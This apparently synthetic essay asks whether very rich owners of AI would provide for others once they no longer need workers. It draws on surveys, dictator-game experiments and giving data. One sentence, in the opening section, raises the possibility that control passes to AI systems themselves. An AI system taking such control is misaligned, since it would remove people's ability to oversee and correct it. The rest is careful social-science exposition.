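# Would the very rich provide for others by choice? Evidence from surveys, giving, taxes and history

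## The question, and what would count as evidence

The very rich provide for other people by paying wages, paying taxes that fund schools and pensions, and giving money away. They do some of this because they care about the people who benefit, and some because they would suffer if they stopped. Workers would leave, voters would raise their taxes, and newspapers would call them misers. In ordinary times the motive hardly matters to the recipients, because they get the same help either way.

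Artificial intelligence (AI) could make it matter a great deal whether the very rich would provide for others by choice. If a small group of people owned AI systems and robots capable of nearly all work, including the work of soldiers and police, they could produce what they want and defend it without anyone else's help. Whether they would still provide for everyone else depends partly on their internalized concern, which means caring about others' welfare enough to give something up for it when nobody is watching, threatening or rewarding them. It also depends on constraint, which means anything outside a person's own values that makes them worse off if they neglect others. Without constraint, the owners would provide for others only as far as their own values led them to.

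### Why owners of AI might stop needing people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out one version of the worry in a 2025 series of essays, The Intelligence Curse. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with mixed economies. A government funded by oil has little to gain from educating its people, because it does not need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect AI to put companies and states in the same position. They argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the institutions' hold on power. Without those reasons, the best ordinary people can hope for is what Drago and Laine call "benevolent charity".

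*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that societies serve human wants partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because economies, armies and governments cannot run without human labour. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, which is mainly why consumers have money to spend. Every modern society has depended on human labour, so the effect of that dependence is easy to underestimate.

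Both arguments are about incentives, and neither measures how much anyone cares about other people. Drago and Laine assume that powerful institutions don't care. That may be a fair assumption about a ministry or a corporation, but it is less obviously fair about a person who owns a corporation. Drago himself told the Limitless Podcast that losing the incentive to care about people does not guarantee neglect. The outcome would then depend on the owners' values, and modest generosity might be enough if a tiny share of a huge output could keep everyone comfortable.

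Kind owners might still not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that control passes to the AI systems themselves, in which case human owners' kindness would matter little. They also expect anyone who holds out against replacing people to lose ground to competitors. Drago and Laine similarly argue that a state that taxed AI to pay everybody a basic income could fall behind its rivals. So an owner's concern for others helps only if the owner is far enough ahead of rivals, or well enough protected from them, to act on it.

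### What makes neglect costly today

Five things now push the rich to provide for others: the need for workers, fear of unrest, law and votes, reputation, and tax relief. AI would weaken some of these more than others.

Of the reasons to provide for others, the need for workers is the most exposed to automation. Drago and Laine point to the technology companies that offered high salaries, free meals and laundry to programmers they could not do without. These benefits kept people from leaving. An employer with a cheaper and better machine has no such reason to spend, and a state with no use for skilled workers loses one of its reasons to pay for schools.

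Fear of unrest constrains rulers because they rely on soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits them. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. From outside, the effect of fear can look like kindness. The Intelligence Curse cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000, and both spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's better record to credible threats of revolt. Fear of revolt still constrains the rich today. In May 2026, Axios' *AI billionaires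 brace for pitchforks* described technology billionaires' plans for sharing AI's gains as attempts to defuse a populist revolt.

It is harder to judge whether law and votes would still protect people who are no longer needed. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its citizens benefited. Drago and Laine cite research in which most states became less democratic after striking oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is some reason to think strong institutions can outlast the need for people, if they are in place beforehand. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and its army. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that the bargain may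 fail when that need ends.

Concern for reputation probably lasts in some form, since a person can want admiration without needing workers. But an owner can choose whose admiration to seek, and a few dozen fellow owners might be as impressed by a private space programme as by a hospital. Tax relief lowers the price of giving. At a 40% tax rate, a fully deductible gift of $100 costs the donor $60. An owner whom no government can tax would not have this incentive.

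### One gift, six possible motives

Suppose the founder of a software company promises $100 million, in instalments, for a children's hospital in her home city that will carry her name. The gift alone is very little evidence of her motives. She might care about the children, but she might also enjoy giving, want standing in the city, hope to calm public anger at the rich, be following her religion, or believe that she owes part of her fortune to others. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), the economist James Andreoni called the pleasure of giving "warm glow" and listed guilt and social pressure among the other motives people can have for donating.

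What separates the motives is how the gift changes when the circumstances do.

| Motive | Telling observation | If the constraints went |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | The state offers to build the hospital, and she moves her money to another need | Lasts, and follows need |
| Warm glow | The state offers to build it, and she wants to pay anyway | Lasts, but may ignore need |
| Status | The city bans donors' names, and she cuts the gift | Lasts while an audience she values rewards giving |
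| Prudence | A campaign to tax billionaires collapses, and she stops the instalments | Ends with the threat |
| Religious duty | The sum follows a rule, such as a tenth of income, and secrecy makes no difference | Lasts as long as the belief, within the rule |
| Fairness | She backs a tax that would take the same sum from her and her peers | Lasts if she still thinks others have a claim |

Strictly speaking, only concern for the recipient counts as internalized concern. But a sense of duty or a view of fairness could lead people to provide for others in much the same way, because neither needs an audience or a threat. Someone who gives out of prudence is responding to an outside constraint.

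Economists have a formal way to separate concern from warm glow. Let x be what the donor spends on herself, g her gift, H what others give to the same cause, and G = g + H the total. One standard version of her preferences is

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where α is the weight she puts on the cause and β the weight she puts on her own act of giving. If her income is w, then x + g = w, and adding H to both sides gives x + G = w + H. Now tax her one dollar and hand it to the cause. Her income w falls by one, H rises by one, and the sum w + H stays where it was. If β is zero she cares only about x and G, so she wants the same total as before, and she cuts her own gift by exactly one dollar. Economists call this complete crowd-out. If instead α is zero, she gives the fraction β of her income whatever others do, and the tax reduces her gift by only β dollars. With β at 0.1, that is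 ten cents.

In *Why Do People Give?* (2014), Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie ran this test with a real charity. They paired each participant with a child affected by a serious house fire, and the American Red Cross used the donations to buy books for that child. The experimenters were the only other source of money for the books, so they controlled H exactly. When the experimenters gave little, crowd-out was 97%, close to what pure concern predicts. When they gave a lot, it fell to 82%, because warm glow matters more once others have covered most of the need. By fitting the model to participants' choices, the experimenters estimated the warm-glow weight at less than a twentieth of the weight on the cause. About 9% of participants acted on warm glow alone.

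Donors who care only about the total amount given are happy to let somebody else pay. A handful of AI owners could therefore all be sincerely concerned about others and still each hold back, expecting another to step in.

Other evidence suggests that people give partly for status. *What do donations buy?* (Harbaugh, 1998) used records from a law school that had published its donors' gifts and then switched to listing donors by bracket. Among the 15 most common gift sizes, the share of donors giving each bracket minimum rose after the switch, and the share giving each other amount fell in all but one case. Changes in students' needs presumably don't explain this pattern. Karlan and McConnell ran a field experiment with donors to a Yale service club and found that the promise of public recognition raised gifts. They also tested in a laboratory whether donors wanted publicity in order to inspire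 others, and found no support for that explanation. Secret gifts also seem to be rare. A Pittsburgh orchestra received 29 anonymous donations out of 2,240 in one year, according to AcaWiki's *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*, a second-hand summary of a paper by Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad. These findings don't prove that the donors didn't care, but they do mean that the size of a public gift overstates how much they would have given in private.

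A single appeal often mixes moral and self-interested motives. Amodei defends higher taxes on the very rich on moral grounds, then adds a "pragmatic" argument for billionaires that if they oppose a good tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". If a billionaire came to support such a tax after reading both arguments, we couldn't tell which one had persuaded him.

### Three grades of evidence and four checks

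Evidence about the rich comes in three grades. The weakest comes from surveys, interviews, pledges and essays, which record stated preferences, or what people say they want or would do. Saying it costs nothing. Choices that cost money are stronger evidence because they show revealed preferences. Someone who gives up $1 million wanted something else more, though as the hospital shows, it may have been their name on a wall. The strongest evidence is a choice made after a constraint changed, because the AI question is about what people do once constraints are removed.

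A door-to-door fundraiser is a small example of this best grade of evidence. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, left flyers on some doorknobs announcing when a collector would call, so households could arrange to be out. The flyer cut the share who opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. A good part of the giving had come from people who would rather not give but disliked saying no in person, though more than half of the total remained when households could opt out.

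How far can a result like this travel? Four checks help, and they apply to any finding, whatever its grade:

- Who was in the sample?
- What did the choice cost them?
- Who benefited?
- Which constraints were still in force?

The doorstep study is only moderately good evidence. It sampled ordinary households, not the rich in particular, and the gifts that disappeared were trivial. The money went to established charities, which people may find easier to support than a large population living permanently at their expense. The flyer also removed only one pressure. Householders who opened the door still faced a collector, and everyone in the study still lived under laws and among neighbours. The Red Cross experiment is limited because its beneficiary was one blameless child in sudden need, and people who help such a child may feel quite differently about millions of strangers without jobs.

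### Whether today's rich can stand in for the owners of AI

If a study passes all four checks and finds that the very rich are less generous than other people, there are two possible explanations. Less generous people, such as those who drive the hardest bargains, may be more likely to become rich (selection), or being rich may make people less generous (treatment). Comparing rich and poor people at one moment cannot separate the two, but following the same people through a change in wealth can. Lottery winners are the obvious case, because chance determines who wins.

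The distinction matters because the two explanations apply to AI differently. If selection is at work, we should study how people come to own AI companies. The people who found or join such companies are hardly a random sample of the public, though there may be "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading them, as Amodei said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026). If treatment is at work, even a well-chosen owner might change. The Intelligence Curse, by Drago and Laine, describes seeking power for the common good and then using it for selfish ends as one of the most typical human failures. It offers no data for this claim, but experiments on power can partly test it.

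Any treatment effect of wealth is harder to predict for very large fortunes. By the figures in Amodei's essay, John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US national income in his day, and Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, is already a larger share. Amodei also imagines personal fortunes well into the trillions. No researcher has observed people that rich, let alone people that rich who also need no one else.

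Studies of the rich report averages over hundreds or thousands of people, and an average is a poor guide to what a handful would do. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of very rich people would provide generously for others without any constraint. If five such people owned everything, and their characters were independent, the chance that none of the five was generous would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Their characters would probably not be independent, because people who rose through the same few companies in the same decade are likely to resemble one another. This makes it more likely that all five would provide, and also more likely that none would.

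## What the very rich say they want: surveys and how to read them

The simplest way to find out whether the very rich would provide for others is to ask them. Their answers are stated preferences, the weakest grade of evidence, and researchers have few of them. A typical survey of 1,000 to 1,500 Americans reaches at most 10 or 15 people in the top 1% of earners, according to *Political Participation by Wealthy Americans* (Cook, Page and Moskowitz, 2013). It reaches one or two people in the top 0.1% and almost never a billionaire.

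Combining several surveys would give a larger group if they recorded exact incomes, but most stop at a top bracket, such as "$150,000 or more", which puts surgeons and billionaires in the same category. Page and Hennessy (2011), in *What Affluent Americans Want From Politics*, partly solved this by using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the American public that had doubled its top bracket in 1977 to $50,000, or about $189,000 in 2008 money. By pooling the surveys of 1977, 1978 and 1980, they isolated 132 people in roughly the top 4% of incomes. Most of them opposed government action to reduce income differences, while most other Americans favoured it. They were also keener than others on spending for space exploration and less keen on spending for welfare and health. However, a family on $189,000 a year is comfortable but not powerful, and these answers are more than 45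 years old.

### Finding rich people and getting them to talk

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, has the best list of rich Americans because it estimates people's wealth from their tax returns. The law lets it supply names for the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, the best survey of American wealth, but not to private researchers. *Interviewing Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2011) reports that only about 10% of the people selected from the richest group complete an interview, which can last two or three hours and covers only economic topics. The survey also leaves out everyone on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, who are the people most like the possible owners of AI.

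People with $40 million are hard to reach for an interview. Interviewers at NORC, the University of Chicago research organisation that runs the Federal Reserve's survey, found that rich people's gatekeepers often have gatekeepers of their own, and that it can take months to arrange a few words with the right person. According to office legend, one very rich person put an interviewer off for a week to check with "Alan", meaning Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. The interview went ahead, apparently with Greenspan's approval.

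Researchers who cannot use tax records need another list of rich people, and each list over-represents a certain kind. A team at Boston College drew its sample from clients of a firm that advises the affluent. Most had more than $25 million, but Page and colleagues thought the group contained too many heirs and too many people with family foundations. Such a sample could easily make the rich look more charitable than they are.

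Political donor files are public and cheap, but they list only people who already spend money on politics. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) approached 16,400 donors. About 7% replied, and the largest donors were the least likely to. They also contacted company founders found through Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. Of these, 16% replied, but founders whose companies had shut down were under-represented.

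### The Survey of Economically Successful Americans

Page, Bartels and Seawright's Survey of Economically Successful Americans and the Common Good was the first to ask a representative sample of roughly the top 1% of wealth-holders about politics, though only around Chicago. They hoped that about half the respondents would come from the top 0.1%, which meant fortunes of roughly $40 million or more. The main obstacle was that no available list identified such people efficiently, according to *Using Targeted Lists for Studies of Rare Populations*, by English, Pedlow and colleagues, who included the project's NORC statisticians.

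The team began with WealthFinder, a commercial list of rich households that retailers buy for marketing. Seawright used Federal Reserve data to build an equation that predicted a household's wealth from its income, home value and other characteristics. Within the top 1%, the equation explained 64% of the variation in wealth. But WealthFinder's income estimates relied on clues such as mailed-in warranty cards, and the list put everyone earning $500,000 or more into one category. An income of $500,000 usually goes with about $10 million in wealth, far less than $40 million.

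The first 21 interviews therefore reached many people who were not rich enough. The team stopped, added data on assets and a list of business executives, and drew a better sample, which produced another 83 interviews. This is why papers from the project report two sample sizes, 83 and 104. All 104 respondents are useful for comparing richer and less rich respondents, but only the 83 can fairly represent the top 1%.

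Interviewers worked from February to June 2011 in four communities, including Chicago and its affluent suburbs. Of the eligible people they selected, 37% completed an interview, a rate Cook and colleagues call remarkably high for such a group. Respondents' average wealth was about $14 million and the median was $7.5 million, although twelve people would not give even a rough figure. The invitations carried eagles and flags and promised recipients a chance to explain how they had succeeded. The team worried that the words "common good" would attract altruists. One respondent complained that the investigators must be "liberal do-gooders", but many participants were conservative Republicans.

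*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) compared wealthy Americans' survey answers with polls of the public. The wealthy respondents were far more conservative on taxes and social programmes.

| Statement or question | Wealthy respondents | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Government should redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich | 17% | 52% |
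| Government should see that everyone who wants work can find a job | 19% | 68% |
| Government should provide jobs for people who cannot find private ones | 8% | 53% |
| Government must see that no one lacks food, clothing or shelter | 43% | 68% |
| Washington should spend whatever it takes to give all children really good public schools | 35% | 87% |
| Would pay more tax so that everyone has health coverage | 41% | 59% |
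| Social Security, the public pension system | More would cut it than expand it | More would expand it than cut it |

The Society Pages, a sociology website, gives the public's figure on heavy taxes as 53%. The rich and the public also differed on the country's most important problem. Among the rich, 32% named budget deficits and 11% named unemployment, according to the Russell Sage Foundation, which paid for the survey. About 9% of American workers were unemployed that year, and the public put jobs and the economy first in national polls.

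With 83 respondents, the margin of error on the 17% who favoured heavy taxes is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance alone cannot explain the 35-point gap with the public's 52%. Refusals cannot easily explain it either, because about 73% of the people who did not take part would have had to favour heavy taxes for the rich as a whole to match the public. Geography is a more serious limitation. Page and Bartels (2013), in *The 1% aren’t like the rest of us*, call the study a pilot and say that only a larger national survey could measure these views precisely or show how they vary by region and industry.

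There is less evidence about the richest people. Page and colleagues found signs that people with $40 million or more were even more conservative than the rest of the sample, but they say only that this "may" be so. Average wealth in the sample was $14 million, so at most two dozen people in it could have had $40 million or more, and probably far fewer did. Extending the trend to people with $100 billion would be a guess.

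The survey gives some reason not to attribute all this to greed. Cook and colleagues asked respondents about their most important recent contact with a federal official. Some had lobbied for themselves, including one who wanted the Treasury to honour a promise of bailout money to a Chicago bank. Others had raised problems that were not their own, such as the health of migrant workers. Among the contacts the researchers could classify, 44% concerned narrow economic interests and 56% broader ones. The researchers suspect that the true share of self-interested contacts was higher, since respondents could choose which contact to call the most important.

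### Technology founders gave different answers

The possible owners of AI are more likely to come from the technology industry than from Chicago's boardrooms and suburbs, so the Crunchbase survey by Broockman and colleagues may be a better guide to their views. In February 2017, 691 founders and chief executives replied to it, 603 of them US citizens or residents.

These founders supported redistribution about as strongly as Democratic voters and donors did. About 83% backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant raising taxes, and 59% wanted more federal spending on the poor. Only 24% said they wanted to live in a society where government provides only defence and policing, compared with 68% of Republican donors. On trade, 44% said policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans.

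Their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. Most said it was too hard to fire workers (82%) and that unions should have less influence (74%). Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, summed up their position for the Stanford Graduate School of Business as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards.

That combination matters for the AI question because unions and regulation constrain owners. Someone who wants to share the proceeds but dislikes limits on how companies operate is, in effect, asking to be trusted to share later. That trust may not be needed while the government can still tax founders, because those who change their minds will have to pay anyway. If the government could no longer tax them, any sharing would depend on whether they had meant what they said.

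Self-interest probably explains some of the hostility to regulation, as David Broockman said. But the founders also opposed regulating industries outside technology, where they had less to gain. The researchers also surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Computer science students already held many of the founders' views, while biology students did not. So the pattern exists at least partly because the industry attracts people who think this way before they have made any money.

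Wording explains some of why the founders sounded so much more generous than the rich of Chicago, since "heavy taxes" to "redistribute wealth" is a harsher phrase than a tax on incomes over $1 million. But both surveys also asked about raising taxes to pay for universal health care, and 82% of the founders were in favor, twice the 41% in Chicago. Party is a more likely explanation. Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, whereas the Chicago sample included many conservative Republicans. Views on taxes and health care tend to split by party among rich Americans as much as among others.

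The founders' answers are also less reliable. Only 16% of the founders approached replied, so a majority of the whole group supports universal health care only if at least 44% of those who didn't reply do. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it. Broockman and colleagues argue that the answers were sincere, because founders' campaign donations also went mainly to Democrats. Those donations cost the founders money, but little compared with the taxes in question. Most of these founders had a net worth above $1 million, which put them in the top 4% of American adults, but many were closer in wealth to a successful dentist than to the owner of a large AI company.

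### What the affluent believe about inequality

Two people who care equally about the poor can want different policies because they disagree about why people are poor. Someone who blames laziness might expect a guaranteed income to make poverty worse, while someone who blames bad luck or a lack of jobs might see it as a remedy.

*Ideology of Affluence* (Klašnja, Rivero and Suhay, 2021) examined whether affluent Americans are more likely than others to hold people responsible for their own economic position. The blog econlife (2020) describes a 2017 survey of 900 people, half of them from the top 5%, in which the researchers separated explanations based on a person's disposition from those based on their situation. In a talk on the project, Suhay, Klašnja and Rivero (2017) cited earlier research suggesting that the affluent tend to favour explanations that justify leaving things as they are.

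Large-scale automation would make that belief harder to hold. A rich person who thought an unemployed man in 2011 should have looked harder for work could hardly say the same of a hundred million people who had lost their jobs to machines. Some opposition to redistribution might therefore fade, but the rich might also find a new reason for it, such as the belief that whoever built the machines has earned everything the machines produce.

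Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *The Wealth Gap in Fairness Preferences*, give some grounds for expecting the second response. They surveyed the top 5% of Americans by income and wealth and found them more willing than the public to accept inequality. The difference came mainly from people who had made their own money, while those born rich held views close to the public's. AI fortunes are new, so most of their owners will have made their own money, though their heirs might be more willing to share.

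Rich people may also misjudge how others are doing. In a Yale survey summarised by the Association of American Universities, Americans with household incomes of $200,000 or more felt that money and connections protected them from failures in schools, health care and public safety. They knew that not everybody had this protection, but they were still more optimistic than other respondents about the average person's finances and ability to cope. Someone with that outlook could care a lot about other people and still provide too little because she thinks they are managing.

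### Elites outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American. Elsewhere, researchers have more often studied people in powerful positions than people with large fortunes. In *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (2005), Elisa Reis and Mick Moore collected studies of politicians, officials, business leaders and other prominent people in Bangladesh, Brazil, Haiti, the Philippines and South Africa. They were testing the sociologist Abram de Swaan's argument that European elites came to support public welfare partly because they thought poverty endangered them too, through disease, crime and revolt.

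The elites in these five countries generally recognised that poverty was severe, but few saw it as a danger to themselves, and they tended to think that ending it was the state's job. It is discouraging that they knew about the suffering around them and did not treat it as their own responsibility. Yet many of them worked for the state or had influence over it, so "the state should act" could have been a sincere view about who can do the job properly rather than an excuse.

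### Polls that find millionaires in favour of wealth taxes

Newspapers regularly report that most millionaires want to pay more tax, often based on polls commissioned by campaign groups. In January 2024, for example, Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich people who campaign for higher taxes on the rich, published a poll by the firm Survation. It covered about 2,300 people in G20 countries who had more than $1 million to invest, not counting their homes. When asked a question that mentioned the cost of living and better public services, 74% supported higher taxes on wealth.

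In the same poll, 75% of respondents supported a 2% wealth tax on billionaires, but support fell to 58% when the tax started at $10 million. Hardly any respondents would have paid the first tax, and most would not have paid the second either. Still, the lower threshold was closer to their own wealth, so the drop would be consistent with some of them being willing to tax only people richer than themselves.

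Pollsters usually find millionaires through online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for small rewards and report their own wealth. This works reasonably well for people with $1 million, who are fairly common. In the online sample that Broockman and colleagues used to represent the American public, 4.4% of 1,636 people called themselves millionaires. The method can fail badly for much rarer groups. Suppose one panel member in 1,000 has more than $10 million, and one in 100 of the others wrongly claims to, either by mistake or to qualify for the reward. A panel of 100,000 would then contain 100 true claims and 999 false ones, so about ten in every eleven people who reported having more than $10 million would not have it.

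Sponsors matter mostly because they choose the questions and which answers to put in the headline. *A Welcome New Twist on America’s Tax Future*, an interview on Inequality.org, reports that Americans show little support for taking money from the wealthy and redistributing it when pollsters ask about the idea in the abstract, but many favour closing tax loopholes for hedge fund managers or expanding Social Security. A group that opposed wealth taxes could get the headline it wanted by asking the abstract question.

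An invented example shows how the cut-off and wording can together affect the answers. A poll covers 1,000 people with at least $1 million. One version asks about a 2% yearly tax on wealth above $10 million to pay for hospitals. The other asks whether government should redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich.

| Respondent's wealth | Number polled | Support the 2% tax for hospitals | Support "heavy taxes" to redistribute |
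|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 900 | 540 (60%) | 360 (40%) |
| $10 million to $50 million | 90 | 27 (30%) | 9 (10%) |
| Over $50 million | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 569 (57%) | 369 (37%) |

With the first wording, a campaigner can truthfully say that 57% of millionaires support a wealth tax, but only 29 of the 100 people who would pay it are in favour. The majority depends on including 900 people who would pay nothing. It also depends on the wording, since only 37% of the same respondents support the tax when asked the harsher question. Readers who see a headline about "millionaires" should check how many of them would owe anything under the tax described.

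### From views on policy to concern for others

All these surveys are mainly about what government should do, and people's answers can be a poor guide to how much they care about others. One respondent might think officials waste money and oppose every tax in the Chicago survey, yet give a tenth of her fortune to clinics each year. Another, with $3 million, might support a wealth tax on billionaires and give nothing. The second would seem more generous from his policy views, but the first would be much more dependable if giving were voluntary.

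Someone who opposes redistribution may say she prefers charity, but her survey answer doesn't show whether she gives. In the Chicago survey, 43% agreed that government must see that nobody goes without food, clothing or shelter. The other 57% presumably included people who would provide these things themselves, people who trusted economic growth to provide them, and people who did not much care whether others went without, but the results don't show how many were in each group.

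A founder who holds back from giving because he expects others to step in may still support a tax that makes all of them pay. He would seem generous in a survey but stingy in the record of charitable gifts. Both results would be accurate, and we would need both to understand him. This is one reason economists have run experiments in which wealthy people must give up their own money to help somebody else.

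Survey answers are better evidence about the politics of the rich than about their character. What the rich say about taxes, pensions and unions is fairly direct evidence of what they would ask for, and they have a good deal of influence over which protections are in place before owners stop needing workers. In the Chicago survey, about half had contacted a federal official or their staff within the previous six months.

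## What people do with money at stake: experiments on the rich, on anonymity and on power

Economists' standard test of generosity is the dictator game. A researcher gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money and lets her pass any part of it to a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about her own payoff would keep everything. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites a pooled analysis of 616 versions of the game, in which dictators gave away 28% of the money on average and about 64% gave something. Dictators rarely give more than half, according to the research summarised in *Altruism by age and social proximity*.

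In the dictator game, the recipient has nothing the dictator needs and no way to punish her. Most people would be in roughly that position if a few owners controlled AI capable of nearly all work. But the dictator still faces other constraints, because she knows that an experimenter is studying her and the recipient usually knows that somebody decided how much to send.

People divide money differently when it is real, even if the sum is tiny. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) compared people dividing real money with people who only imagined it. In an online sample of 1,195, the imagined splits clustered around half and half, while the real ones varied more. The same happened in a second experiment with £5. A survey would therefore make these people look more alike, and more committed to equal shares, than they are.

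### Selfishness and dislike of waste

In the basic game, every dollar the dictator gives up reaches the recipient. When governments redistribute money, some of what the rich lose usually reaches no one else. Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* explains that the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket for this reason. Researchers can include such losses in the game by changing the price of giving from round to round. In one round the dictator might pay $2 to send the recipient $1, and in another only 50 cents.

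Economists describe a dictator's choices with the function

U = [a·x^r + (1 − a)·y^r]^(1/r)

where x is the money that goes to her and y the money that goes to the other player. The weight a shows how far she favours herself. At a = 1 she is completely selfish, and at a = 0.5 she counts the other player's payoff as much as her own. The number r, which can be anything up to 1, shows whether she cares more about equality or efficiency. With r close to 1 she wants the total to be as large as possible, however unevenly it is split. With a very negative r she wants equal payoffs, however much money the transfer wastes. Economists usually call people with r above zero efficiency-focused and people with r below zero equality-focused.

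Suppose she has m dollars and it costs her p dollars to send one. She can choose any x and y for which x + p·y = m, and the pair she likes best satisfies

x/y = [a·p/(1 − a)]^(1/(1 − r))

For example, two dictators, Anna and Ben, might each have $100 and an a of 0.5. Anna leans towards equality because her r is −1, while Ben leans towards efficiency because his is 0.5.

| Cost of sending $1 | Anna keeps | Anna's recipient gets | Ben keeps | Ben's recipient gets |
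|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $41 | $29 | $67 | $17 |
| $1.00 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $0.50 | $59 | $83 | $33 | $133 |

When it costs $1 to give someone $1, Anna and Ben give the same amount. When half of every gift is lost, Ben looks less generous than Anna. When gifts are doubled, he gives up $67 and she gives up only $41. So a person who dislikes waste may be very generous if giving is cheap.

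Among people who strongly favour themselves, r matters even at a price of $1. If Anna and Ben both had an a of 0.9, Anna would still give $25 and Ben about $1.20. Someone who cares only a little about others might provide for them fairly well if large gaps bother her. But the formula assumes that she would give the same share of $100 billion as of $100, and no experiment has tested that.

A dislike of waste might also matter less in an automated economy. Much of the waste in redistribution today comes from taxes and benefits that discourage people from working. If machines did the work, discouraging people from working would waste little, and an owner like Ben would have less reason to hold back from sharing.

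### Yale law students, Dutch millionaires and future managers

In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits used the changing-price game to compare a future elite with other Americans. They tested 208 Yale law students in 2007, 2010 and 2013, according to *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Each student made several choices at different prices, and the researchers paid out one at random, so the stakes were no more than tens of dollars. Boston University reports that efficiency-focused students outnumbered equality-focused ones by four to one at Yale and by about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates. A broad sample of American adults split about evenly. The Yale students were also much more likely to make purely selfish choices, according to *Study suggests elite in US favor efficiency over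 equality* (2015).

Students who favoured equality in the game were more likely to take jobs at non-profit organisations, where they presumably earned much less than the $160,000 that top law firms were offering. An earlier paper, *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014), found that the same measure predicted ordinary Americans' political decisions.

The finding about selfishness is less certain than the one about efficiency. The Yale students played a version in which everyone was both a dictator and another player's recipient, while the other Americans played the standard version. A student who expects a stranger to send her money may feel less obliged to send any herself. *Are elites really less fair-minded?* (Nax and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with the same rules for both groups. Under the standard rules, it found no significant difference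 in selfishness between elites and others, and if anything the elites were less selfish. The elites gave less only in the two-way version, and only when each dollar given up brought the recipient less than $2.

*Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) reports experiments with roughly 600 clients of a Dutch bank who each had at least €1 million in their accounts. Those who divided €100 with a person on a low income gave away about 70% of it, two and a half times the usual average. Those who played the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, offered slightly less, about 64%.

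That comparison is among the most encouraging results for anyone who would have to rely on the goodwill of the rich. A selfish player has more reason to be generous when the recipient can retaliate, yet these millionaires gave more to people who had no power over them. But their generosity cost them very little. A gift of €70 is 0.007% of €1 million, and the same share of a $100 billion fortune would be a single payment of $7 million.

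Other researchers ask participants to act as spectators, dividing real pay between two strangers with none of their own money at stake. Their choices show what they think is fair, but not what they would sacrifice for it. Cohn and colleagues used this method in their study of the richest 5% of Americans, discussed earlier with the survey evidence. In the version published in 2023 as *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, the wealthy moved less money to the lower-paid worker than the other 95% did. This difference accounted for 45% of the gap in voting between the two groups in the 2016 presidential election.

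Preuss, Reyes and colleagues ran a spectator experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University (*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, 2026). They recruited the students in compulsory classes, which reduced the risk of attracting only people interested in fairness studies. The students could redistribute money between two workers, one of whom had won $6 and the other nothing, by moving any part of the $6 to the loser. Some winners had been picked by a coin toss, and others had won by encrypting more words.

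The researchers measured the result with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when the winner keeps everything. When a coin toss decided the winner, the students' splits had an average Gini of 0.425, compared with 0.292 for four representative American samples combined. The loser therefore got roughly $1.70 from the students and $2.10 from the public. When the winner had done more work, the gap nearly closed, with the loser getting about $1.20 from the students and $1.30 from the public.

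AI owners probably think they earned their fortunes. If so, the second comparison is more relevant than the first, and it suggests that ordinary people in the owners' place might not be much more willing to share. The coin-toss gap also depends on which group the MBA students are compared with. They did not differ significantly from two of the four public samples. The wealthy Americans in Cohn's study shared less than their own comparison group, but they left a Gini of 0.271, slightly more equal than the four-sample average. Differences between studies are about as large as the difference between the rich and everyone else.

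The students differed most from the public in how they reacted to waste. When the loser received only 50 cents for each dollar taken from the lucky winner, their Gini rose by 0.21. In the one representative American sample that faced the same choice, it rose by 0.01, which could easily be chance. But Preuss and colleagues reanalysed that sample and found a rise of 0.17 among people with household incomes above $100,000, so sensitivity to waste is evidently not limited to business schools.

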